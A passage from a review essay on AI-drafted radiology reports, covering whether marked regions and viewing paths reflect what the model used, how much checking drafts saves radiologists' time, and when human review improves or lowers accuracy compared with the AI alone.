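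The result also casts doubt on an explanation the same two researchers gave in an earlier paper, *PSF-Med* (2026). They found that when rewording a question changed a model's answer, the model's attention to the correct region was 41% lower than when the answer stayed the same. They suggested that the answer changed because the model had not attended to the evidence, though they called attention an imperfect proxy. If attention doesn't track what affects the answer, that explanation may be wrong.

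The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that uses a drafting model's attention weights and other internal signals to map each answer to parts of the image. The report rightly calls the tool exploratory and not a validated capability.

The heatmap results may not apply to boxes that a model writes as coordinates, because these are a different kind of output. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave open whether models built to mark regions do better. They also found that results can depend on the images. Covering the areas radiologists had boxed strongly affected CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist model, on one collection of images but had almost no effect on another. A hospital would therefore need to repeat a developer's test on its own X-rays.

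Some evidence suggests that accurate localisation is a sign of quality. Among the models compared in *XBench* (2025), those better at recognising diseases were generally better at locating them too. That could help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't establish that any particular sentence in a report came from the region marked beside it.

### Viewing paths written after the fact

GazeX can produce a lifelike viewing path without searching for anything, since it marks regions about as realistically when it receives the radiologists' findings as when it writes its own. It could presumably do the same for a finding suggested by a request form. A viewing path is therefore not necessarily a record of reasoning, although its order makes it look even more like one than marked regions do.

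*Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it marks a region with a box. The training examples came from a system that already had the correct box, because reasoning written without the answer could have justified the wrong region. Removing or replacing the written reasoning moved the trained model's boxes substantially, so the text affects them. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the text reflects the model's internal computation, and that some of it may be decorative.

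The link can also fail in the other direction, from coordinates to text. *S-Chain* (2025) trained a medical model on text that included box coordinates. The model often named anatomical structures but gave little weight to the coordinates, and its reasoning was sometimes incomplete or invented.

ARIVE is more likely to use the regions it displays, because the model receives a crop of each region before describing it. Huang and colleagues compared versions trained with and without these crops on 142 X-rays. The crops raised the accuracy of the findings in the intermediate steps from 0.310 to 0.413, and in the final reports from 0.374 to 0.411. They evidently provide useful information on average. Researchers could test whether a particular sentence depends on its crop by, for example, substituting another patient's heart region and checking whether the sentence about the heart changes.

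A radiologist gave ARIVE's sequences an average of 4.90 out of 5 for traceability, which is whether the main judgements in the report can be traced to earlier steps. Region placement scored lower, at 4.30. A high traceability score shows that the report follows from the written sequence, but not that the sequence describes how the model worked.

### Whether a place to look is enough

Developers can argue that a radiologist checking a draft only needs to know where to look, regardless of what evidence the model used. This is a good argument for clear-cut errors. A colleague's suggestion to "check behind the heart" can be useful even if it was a guess. If the box marking a reported nodule contains only clear lung, the radiologist can delete the sentence without knowing why the model wrote it.

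Checking the marked region works less well when the image is ambiguous, because the radiologist then has to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. Suppose the white area at the lung base looks equally likely to be pneumonia or fluid, and the AI, when it relies on the image, is four times as likely to write "pneumonia" for a patient with pneumonia as for one with fluid. Its answer should then raise the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 80%. But if the AI took its answer from the cough on the request form, which the radiologist has already considered, the probability should stay at 50%, and the radiologist can't tell this from the box because it looks the same in both cases.

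Faithfulness therefore matters most for findings that are hardest to check by eye. A good explanation of a wrong answer can mislead in these same cases, as it did in Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

### Why a viewing path cannot show that nothing was missed

The invented draft omits the pneumothorax, so no box marks it. Such omissions may be a large part of the problem in practice. Khan and colleagues found that their model, CogRad, left out 41% to 44% of the findings in radiologists' reports.

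ARIVE's sequences can expose a few omissions, because the model sometimes includes a finding in the sequence but leaves it out of the report. Of 449 findings in 100 sequences, 23 were missing from the reports, including five mentions of pneumonia and one of a pleural effusion. A simple program could compare each sequence with its report and restore the missing findings. But most findings that the reports omit are probably missing from the sequences too. In a separate sample of 100 cases, ARIVE's reports lacked about 29% of the observations in the radiologists' reports.

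Lee and colleagues expect GazeX's path to provide "coverage assurance". But the image encoder processes the whole X-ray, whatever path the model later writes, so the model may have information from areas the path skips. It may also mark an area without recognising what is there.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how convincing a missed finding can look. Four models were given the same X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax, and two of them denied it in fluent anatomical language. One of these outputs explained that a pneumothorax would appear as a clear space between the lung and the chest wall and that no such space was present. If a viewing path along the edge of the lung had accompanied that explanation, the denial would have looked like the result of a careful check.

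Even a true recording of a radiologist's eyes can't show that nothing was missed. In an experiment described by Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung nodules while researchers tracked their gaze. The researchers sorted the missed nodules into three groups:

| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
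| Search | Never rested on the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Rested on it briefly and moved on | about 25% |
| Decision | Rested on it for longer, but the radiologist did not report it | about 45% |

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* separates recognition errors from decision errors at 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, but it doesn't affect the combined total of the two error types. For about 70% of the missed nodules, a perfect record of where the radiologist looked would have shown that they had looked in the right place.

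Other experiments support the same conclusion. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* reports that when radiologists looked at a nodule but still missed it, they looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites a study in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition errors were also 20% more common when an image contained several targets, as the invented patient's X-ray does.

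It is still reasonable to want a record of coverage, because people remember poorly where they have looked. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. But warnings about unexamined areas would often be unhelpful, since experts learn which areas they can skip. In one CT study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

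### Reading the image before seeing the draft

A radiologist who reads the image first may find abnormalities the AI omitted, with or without a viewing path. Suppose the AI omits 40% of abnormalities and the radiologist alone would miss 30%. If their misses were unrelated, only 12% of abnormalities would be missed by both. The real share would be higher because faint abnormalities are hard for both to detect.

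Glancing at the image first may not be enough to prevent missed findings. In the experiment with 220 physicians, opening the X-ray first did not stop most of them from missing a pneumothorax when the AI suggested pneumonia. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study recorded a diagnosis first and rarely changed it. It is probably safer for radiologists to write down their findings before the draft appears, although neither experiment compared this with showing the draft first.

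Lee and colleagues also put the AI second, proposing that uncertain radiologists consult GazeX only on a second pass. This could help with decision errors. The lung cancer review offers some support, reporting that performance improved by 16% when readers got a second look at an image with feedback on where their own gaze had lingered. That feedback came from an eye tracker, so regions marked by an AI might work better or worse.

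A second pass reserved for uncertain cases would catch few search errors, because a radiologist who never looked at an abnormality has no reason to feel uncertain about it. To catch those errors, radiologists would have to check the AI's output after every first reading. Doing both a full reading and a check would lose much of the time that a draft might save.

### Software that checks the draft

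Software can check every draft without tiring, but what it catches depends on how developers build it. CogRad checks its own sentences, yet about 44% of the findings it stated were absent from the radiologists' reports. The checker's training may partly explain this. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the checker learns from sentences in real reports and pushes their scores towards 0.9, so training never teaches it to give a false sentence a low score.

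*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) takes a more promising approach by training a separate model on both real and deliberately false findings. For each finding in a draft, the model predicts whether it is real and where it should be, and the software compares that location with the one in the draft. This could catch both the false nodule and the misplaced effusion in the invented draft. Like CogRad, it can't detect omissions such as the pneumothorax. Only software that searches the image independently, such as Warr and colleagues' classifiers, can flag those.

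Other checks don't examine the image. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for liver CT. Segmentation software outlines the liver and any lesions, an ordinary program calculates the size of each outlined lesion, and a language model arranges the results into a report. A final check flags any number in the report that doesn't come from the calculated measurements.

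This should stop the language model from inventing measurements, but it can't detect a wrong outline. If the software outlines 8,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each measuring 0.8 by 0.8 by 1.5 mm, the program multiplies these figures and reports a 7.7 mL lesion. The number passes the check even if the outlined object is a normal blood vessel. A traceable size can also be misleading because the program measures each lesion along the scanner's axes. A thin lesion 30 mm long lying at 45 degrees would be reported as about 21 by 21 mm.

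Mansour and colleagues state that the checks "do not validate segmentation accuracy". On 51 scans, the software detected 75.6% of the lesions, and 68.9% of the lesions it outlined were real. About three in ten lesions in the resulting reports would therefore be false, each with a properly sourced volume, and about a quarter of the real lesions would be missing. The radiologist sees the outlines on the CT slices, which should expose some of the false lesions, but the missed lesions have no outline.

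Checks on text have the same weakness. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, gave six language models 48 invented cases that required them to write radiology records, such as a note on whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, for example a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Without checks on what they wrote, the models made at least one serious error in 19.4% of attempts. Fixed rules and a second language model acting as a checker reduced this to 13.2%, but about two thirds of the actions they blocked were correct. In the cases with a misleading document, 58% of the serious errors in written statements cited that document as their source, so a reviewer who followed the citation would have found a real document that supported the error.

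## Whether checking an AI draft saves time

A radiologist who has a draft must still read the image, because the draft may leave something out. The draft mainly saves writing, but the radiologist has to check and correct it. It saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the report would have.

### Where the time goes

The times in this example are made up. Suppose that without AI, a radiologist takes 40 seconds to read the invented patient's chest X-ray and 60 seconds to dictate the report, or 100 seconds in total. With the AI's draft, the radiologist takes a first look at the image, checks the four stated findings, searches the rest of the image for omissions, and edits the text. The edits correct the severity of the oedema, change the side of the effusion to left, delete the nodule and add the pneumothorax. Suppose too that boxes halve the time needed to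 check each finding, which is a generous assumption for the oedema.

| Part of the work | Draft without boxes | Draft with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the image | 10 s | 10 s |
| Checking four stated findings | 32 s | 16 s |
| Searching for omissions | 30 s | 30 s |
| Making four edits | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 92 s | 76 s |

Reading the image takes 40 seconds with or without a draft. The draft replaces 60 seconds of dictation with 52 seconds of checking and editing, or 36 seconds if it has boxes. The boxes save 16 seconds by making the stated findings faster to check. They don't shorten the search for omissions or reduce the corrections the radiologist has to make.

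Each additional false finding takes 4 seconds to check with a box and 5 seconds to delete. Three more would bring the total to 103 seconds, so the radiologist would have been quicker without the draft. If the draft had no boxes, each false finding would take 8 seconds to check and 5 to delete, and one more would be enough to make using the draft slower than working without it.

A more accurate model can therefore save more time than boxes do. Qwen3.5 made 1.5 more unsupported observations per report than ARIVE. At 13 seconds each, these would add about 20 seconds per report, more than the boxes save in this example.

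Software that only marks suspicious places is less likely to save time than software that drafts the report, because the radiologist still dictates the whole report and has to check the marks as well. In Hardner's *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection tools can slow radiology down because radiologists have to "track down all of the detections" and work out which are false. Langlotz thinks AI drafts do save time, since the radiologist no longer starts with a blank page.

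The radiologist in the example could save the most time by not searching for omissions. That would save at least 30 seconds, nearly twice as much as the boxes do, but would leave the pneumothorax out of the signed report. Researchers who measure only time can't distinguish skipping the search from checking efficiently.

### CT drafts that give locations in words

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one of the better-designed timing experiments with *Astra*, a model that drafts reports for chest and abdominal CT. The six radiologists were three juniors and three mid-level radiologists with five to ten years since licensing. Two from each group reported the 40 scans for each body region. Each radiologist reported half of the scans with Astra's draft and half without, then swapped the halves after two weeks. They therefore reported every scan assigned to them both ways, and the AI-assisted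 reading came first for half of them.

| | Without Astra | With Astra | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, junior | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 28.5% |
| Chest CT, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 30.7% |
| Abdominal CT, junior | 467 s | 391.5 s | 16.1% |
| Abdominal CT, mid-level | 442.5 s | 415 s | 6.1% |

Wang and colleagues think the abdominal savings were smaller because Astra suggested more findings that the radiologists had to verify, such as small kidney cysts and hardened arteries. The extra work seems to have improved the reports, a benefit that measuring only speed would miss. A senior radiologist who didn't know which reports had used AI rated juniors' abdominal reports 11.0% more complete with Astra, and mid-level readers' reports 11.6% more complete.

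Astra gives locations only in text, so radiologists saved this time without boxes or key slices. Boxes may help most on abdominal CT. If checking suggestions took up much of the time saved there, a link to the right slice could recover some of it. The experiment didn't test a version with boxes or links.

Each row covers only two radiologists, so personal habits may have affected the results a good deal. On chest CT without AI, the mid-level readers took 159.5 seconds longer than the juniors, which is more than the 108 seconds Astra saved the juniors. The exact percentages may not hold for other radiologists, although all four groups were faster with the draft.

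### How much of the saving comes from the form

Many AI reporting tools change the format of a report and also supply its content. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, separated the effects of these two changes at University Hospital Aachen. Two medical students and six radiology residents reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three sessions at least two weeks apart. In the first session, they typed free text, with keyboard shortcuts for common phrases. In the second, they filled in a form, choosing a grade from a list for each of a few findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid on either side. In the third, an AI model had already filled in the same form, and they could change its answers.

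| Average time per X-ray | Free text | Empty form | Form prefilled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight readers | 88.1 s | 37.3 s | 25.0 s |
| Four novices | 114.0 s | 51.0 s | 31.1 s |
| Four more experienced readers | 62.2 s | 23.6 s | 18.8 s |

The form saved about 51 of the 63 seconds, or 80%, and the AI saved the other 12. Compared with the empty form, the AI reduced the time by 33%. If the researchers had compared only the first and last sessions, they might have credited the AI with a 72% reduction. For the more experienced readers, the AI saved a further 4.8 seconds, which could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

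The form also saved time because it had fewer fields than the version the hospital uses in practice. The experimental version left out the fields for pneumothorax and for bone and soft tissue abnormalities, so a reader who spotted the invented patient's pneumothorax would have had nowhere to record it.

All the readers completed the sessions in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from remembering the X-rays. Khoobi and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain much, because accuracy did not rise between the first two sessions. The study also compared the form with typed text, so the benefit may be smaller in hospitals where radiologists dictate.

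### Halved reporting times at NVIDIA

The chipmaker NVIDIA has reported some of the largest time savings, for models that write out their reasoning along with a structured report. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two experienced radiologists reported 10 chest X-rays. For the eight abnormal ones, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5 when the radiologists could copy and edit the AI's reasoning and report. For the two normal ones, it hardly changed, because reporting software already supplies a standard text for normal X-rays and the AI could save little writing.

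The same group's CT model produced a similar result in *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists reported five chest and five abdominal scans, and their average time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13.

In both assessments, the radiologists first reported each case without AI and then, after a short distraction, reported the same case with it, having already reached a diagnosis. In the invented example, a radiologist who remembered the image perfectly would need only the 60 seconds of dictation the second time, and would save 40% of the time even without AI. The real effect of memory was probably smaller, but it could explain much of the halving in time. In the CT paper, Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that recall and reading order may have influenced the result, and call the study preliminary.

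The CT times are also self-reported, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists in Munich each wrote reports on 50 chest X-rays with and without software that suggested the next words as they typed. One took 9.4% longer on average with the suggestions, yet gave the software 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed.

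Across all three, the average writing time fell from 114 seconds to 105, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Pellegrini and colleagues found a clearer saving of 18.3% for the reports that had taken longest to write without AI, and they suggest that the software helps most with complex cases. However, some reports take a long time because the radiologist paused or lost concentration, and those would probably go faster on another attempt with or without AI. For the same reason, the quickest reports should become slower, and they did, by 12.7%. Sorting the X-rays by number of abnormalities avoids this problem, and the largest saving then was for those with only one.

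### Draft reports in hospital use

The largest study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), measured how long radiologists took in ordinary work before and after they began using AI drafts at Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals. The drafts appeared as text in the radiologists' usual reporting software within seconds of the X-ray. Documentation took an average of 159.8 seconds for 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft, compared with 189.2 seconds for the same number that the same radiologists had reported before they had drafts.

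The time saving was 15.5%, enough to reduce the radiologist shifts needed for these X-rays from about 79 to 67. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the saving. The estimate is imprecise, at 29.4 seconds with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. The study also wasn't randomised. Radiologists had to select the template that contained the draft, and they may have done so more often when they expected it to help.

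The radiologists' changes amounted to 31% of the words in the AI draft for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts, but the study found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two groups. Editing a draft can apparently be quicker than starting afresh even when it needs a lot of rewriting, perhaps because many of the changes concern wording and don't require another look at the image.

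This gain is much smaller than NVIDIA's, and more believable for everyday practice. Other hospitals may see about the same gain from drafts of similar quality. The model dates from 2023, though, and a newer one might need fewer corrections.

An AI draft can save time for the radiologist who edits it but add time for the one who reviews the result. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a prospective study from 2025, junior radiologists edited chest X-ray drafts written by an AI model called Janus-Pro-CXR. They were still substantially faster than unaided colleagues when the image showed three or more abnormalities. But a senior radiologist then reviewed, revised and finalised every report, so a hospital would need to time both stages to know how much time it had saved.

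Some products avoid most of the checking by working from the radiologist's own findings. Rad AI sells software that turns dictated findings into an impression. Its co-founder, Jeff Chang, says in Hardner's article that the software saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That is a vendor's figure, but it is plausible that such software saves time without showing any visual evidence. The radiologist has already examined the image and only has to check that the summary matches the dictation.

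### What boxes add to a draft

None of these studies compared the same draft with and without boxes. The Northwestern and Astra results show that text alone can save time, but not whether boxes would save more. The Aachen study separated the effect of the form from that of the AI, but nobody has yet separated the effect of boxes from that of the draft.

In NVIDIA's chest X-ray assessment, radiologists read each X-ray unaided, then with only a list of the abnormalities the AI had detected, and then with the AI's full reasoning. They mostly disagreed that the list saved time. Given a label such as "pneumothorax", they still had to find the abnormality and describe it. A box would show them where it was, which supports the developers' argument, but they would still have to write the description. The full reasoning did save time, but it came with a finished report as well as more detail about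 each finding, so it is impossible to tell which of the two helped.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested something closer to an evidence-linked report, though outside radiology. Their software drafts feedback for patients with long-term illnesses and puts a chart of the patient's data beside the sentences it supports. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and changed only about 8% of the content, but they did not feel that they had saved time. Their average score was 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant the same effort as writing by hand.

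Zhang and colleagues explain that the physicians felt responsible for the result and therefore verified everything, however good the draft was. The charts may have made each check easier, but they didn't reduce the number of checks. The comparison relied on the physicians' impressions and didn't include the draft without charts, so the charts might have saved time compared with the same draft alone. Radiologists have more to gain from being shown where to look, because finding a small nodule in hundreds of CT slices is harder than reading a blood pressure chart.

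Editing an AI draft can also take longer than expected. *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) reported that evaluating a report took 0.85 minutes longer per case when a radiologist first edited the AI's text. The experiment was about judging reports, so the timing may not match clinical practice, but marking image regions with a box would not have removed the need to proofread the text.

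### Faster checking or less checking

The Aachen study best shows how readers save time, because an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The table shows the average number of seconds they spent looking at the X-ray and at the report.

| | Free text | Empty form | Form prefilled by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, X-ray | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Novices, report | 13.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.1 s |
| More experienced readers, X-ray | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
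| More experienced readers, report | 9.2 s | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |

The novices' share of looking time spent on the X-ray rose from 68% with free text to 74% with either form, which supports Khoobi and colleagues' conclusion that structured reporting guides attention towards the image. But the novices looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long with the prefilled form as with free text, so they did not use the time saved on writing to study the image. The more experienced readers looked at the X-ray for about as long in every session, which is more consistent with efficient checking than the novices' pattern.

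The empty and prefilled forms did not differ statistically significantly on any eye-tracking measure, so the AI's own effect on looking time is uncertain. With both forms, readers concentrated on the central and lower parts of the lungs, where most of the listed findings appear, and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs. The invented patient's pneumothorax is at the top of the right lung. A form or draft that doesn't mention a region may therefore save time partly because it leads readers to search there less.

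Looking less did not make the novices less accurate on the findings in the form. Their agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.54 with the empty form to 0.71 with the prefilled one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the AI's answers agreed with the panel even more closely, so novices could have improved just by accepting more of them. The score also doesn't measure accuracy on findings that the form left out.

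Wang and colleagues describe a similar change with Astra, which let radiologists shift some effort from searching for abnormalities to verifying the ones it suggested. Searching less is safe only to the extent that the draft is complete. In one example, Astra alone missed a small pouch in the wall of the windpipe, the radiologist alone missed a tiny lung nodule, and their joint report covered nearly everything. A radiologist who had only verified Astra's findings would have missed the pouch.

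Some evidence suggests that radiologists can save time without lowering quality. At Northwestern, colleagues who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had used AI found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other addenda to 17 of the reports written with AI drafts and 16 of the earlier reports. In the Munich experiment, the radiologist who accepted the largest share of suggestions spent 27% less time writing and had almost the same automatic accuracy score as without AI. Neither result suggests that the radiologists had stopped checking, though the Northwestern reviewers agreed with each other only moderately and could have missed a small decline.

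The AI drafts that those Northwestern radiologists checked did omit some findings. Among 97,651 X-rays, final reports recorded 33 unexpected pneumothoraces that led to a call to the patient's clinical team. A program that screened the AI drafts for such cases missed nine of them. Nearly all nine were small or uncertain, and the drafts had stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

Boxes could speed up checking without improving it. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes reduced the time physicians spent considering the AI's advice, but there was no sign that they raised the catch rate. To tell whether faster readers are checking efficiently, researchers would have to time radiologists on drafts with known omissions as well as false findings, and see whether those who finish sooner still add what is missing.

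## Whether human review makes the final report more accurate than the AI alone

A radiologist who reviews an AI report can correct its errors but can also replace correct statements with wrong ones. Review makes the final report more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and o the wrong override rate. The reviewer turns a wrong answer into a right one in e × c of all cases, and a right answer into a wrong one in (1 − e) × o. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

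e × c > (1 − e) × o

which is the same as

e > o / (o + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If the AI is wrong less often than that, releasing its answers without review produces fewer errors.

The experiment with 220 physicians, in which the AI was wrong 25% of the time, supplies both rates for boxes and for example images.

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong override rate (o) | 7.2% | 14.7% |
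| Catch rate (c) | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Break-even error rate, o / (o + c) | 23% | 36% |
| Accuracy after review | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 75% |

At these rates, physicians reviewing 1,000 diagnoses with boxes would correct 59 of the 250 wrong diagnoses and change 54 of the 750 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain of five is too small to distinguish from zero. With example images, they would correct 65 and change 110 to wrong ones.

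A more accurate AI makes review harder to justify. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and physicians with boxes behaved as before, review would lower accuracy from 90% to 86%. Physicians would have to cut their wrong overrides from 7.2% to below 2.6% to do better than the AI alone. They might well override a better AI less often, but they might then also catch fewer of its errors.

These break-even rates are illustrations, not figures for a radiology department to use, because the advice was simulated, the eight patients were specially selected, and most of the physicians were residents or worked outside radiology. The rates also depend heavily on one patient, whose rib fracture the AI had correctly reported. That fracture accounted for 25 of the 42 wrong overrides with boxes. Without that patient, the break-even rate falls from 23% to 12% for boxes and from 36% to 24% for example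 images.

### Where the AI alone did better

In the Aachen study, readers who could edit the AI's prefilled form reached an agreement of 0.71 with the expert panel, while the AI's unedited answers scored 0.81. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the form, but it also means that their edits, on balance, moved the answers away from the panel's. The AI had some advantages, since it had trained on about 122,000 X-rays from the same hospital and none of the eight readers was a board-certified radiologist.

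Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalyzed two larger experiments, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. They also found that clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. The order was the same in all six settings into which they divided 8,723 readings, by experimental design and by whether clinicians had the patient's history or an explanation from the AI.

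The score measures how close a reader's probabilities are to the correct diagnosis. A reader who puts the chance of a disease at 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. On chest X-rays, clinicians with AI scored 0.002 to 0.019 above unaided clinicians and 0.014 to 0.025 below the AI alone. On melanoma, clinicians with AI scored 0.021 below the AI alone without explanations and 0.033 below it with them. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations narrowed the gap.

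On prostate MRI, radiologists who were shown the suspicious areas were also less accurate on average than the AI alone. Chen (2025), in *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, had eight radiologists look for significant cancers with an AI that outlined suspected lesions. They first diagnosed 75 cases, deciding on each one alone and then reconsidering with the AI's answer. Later they saw how accurate they and the AI had been, and read 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. They were more accurate with the AI than without it, and improved further in the later study, but their average accuracy remained below that of the AI alone. A few radiologists using the AI were more accurate than it was.

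Letting the AI make the final decision may sometimes use the radiologist's knowledge better. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists had an average balanced accuracy of 0.698 alone and 0.743 with AI support. The AI scored 0.824 alone and 0.841 with support from the radiologists. Their assessments evidently contained some information that the AI lacked, but accuracy was much lower when the radiologists made the final decision.

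### Where readers and AI did better together

In some mammography studies, radiologists using AI were more accurate than either unaided radiologists or the AI alone. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested how accurately six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories. The AI alone had an F1 score of 52.9 out of 100. With its help, senior radiologists' scores rose from 51.1 to 55.0 and mid-level radiologists' scores rose from 46.1 to 56.4. Mid-level radiologists probably overtook seniors by chance, since there were only six readers.

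A much larger prospective study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* by Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. It followed 24,543 women in South Korea's screening programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Breast specialists recorded their decisions before and after seeing the AI's marks. General radiologists did the same in a simulation that did not affect the women's care.

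| Who decided | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast specialists with AI | 140 | 1,113 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |
| General radiologists | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 1,690 |

Breast specialists using AI found 12 more cancers than the AI alone and recalled 422 fewer women. General radiologists using the same AI found 8 fewer cancers than the AI alone and recalled 155 more women. The differences in recalls are statistically significant, but the differences in cancers found could be due to chance.

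The comparison slightly favours the specialists because they decided which women came back for tests, so a cancer that only the AI had flagged would not count as found by screening. This can't have affected many cancers that were found during follow-up, since 148 cancers were confirmed in total.

This pattern fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on many kinds of task, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The break-even condition helps to explain this, because when the AI is strong, reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct answers they could wrongly change.

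### What makes errors complementary

Human review can make the report more accurate only if the reader and the AI make different errors. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls this benefit diagnostic complementarity. It says some difference is likely because human errors often come from fatigue, distraction or a failure to perceive something, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar kinds of image or missing context.

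*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared what radiologists and an AI had detected on the mammograms of 454 survivors, all of whom had developed cancer in the other breast. Its results can be used to count the cancers that both detected.

| | AI detected | AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist detected | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologist missed | 66 | 145 |

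The AI found 271 cancers and radiologists found 243. Both missed the same 145 cancers, compared with about 85 if their misses had been unrelated. Many of the 145 were probably hard or impossible to see on a mammogram, and doctors found them by ultrasound or other means.

A perfect combination of the AI's and radiologists' findings would have included 309 cancers, 38 more than the AI found alone. But to reach that total, a radiologist reviewing the AI's results would also have to accept the 66 cancers that the AI had found and radiologists had missed. A reviewer who added all 38 but rejected 40 of the 66 would find two fewer cancers than the AI alone. These figures don't count false alarms, which a reviewer might also remove.

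Other studies also find that the errors of AI and radiologists partly overlap. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations about which an AI was uncertain. Sending an AI's uncertain cases to radiologists therefore gives them the cases they also find hardest. In Denmark, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set an AI to the same specificity as the radiologists who read each mammogram first. Among 249,402 screenings, the AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the first readers flagged almost the same number, 1,291. But the AI flagged 117 of the interval cancers, while the first readers flagged only 39. The AI flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening, partly because those are by definition cancers that radiologists had noticed.

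The reviewer also has to recognise who is right when they and the AI disagree. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) studied this in 227 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment that Khosravi and Huo also used. AI assistance lowered the average error rate only from 9.91% to 9.39%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since a radiologist who knows when they are likely to be wrong can defer to the AI in those cases and overrule it in others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the radiologists in this experiment gave the AI too little weight and treated its answer as independent of their own.

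Chen estimated how accurate the prostate radiologists could have been if they had made the best possible use of their own answers and the AI's. This estimate was at least as high as the accuracy of either alone, so a gain was possible. Outside radiology, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that physicians answering clinical questions with an AI assistant scored below leading models alone, but would have outscored their assistant if they had added all its recommendations to their own plans. A displayed box could help radiologists get more of this possible gain, but only if it helped them judge which answer was right.

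### Overrides in hospital practice

Hospitals can easily count how often radiologists override an AI, but they can't easily tell how often those overrides are correct. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, before and after a health system introduced AI. When the AI detected a clot, the software moved the scan to the top of the reading list and displayed the key slice with a heatmap. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative results.

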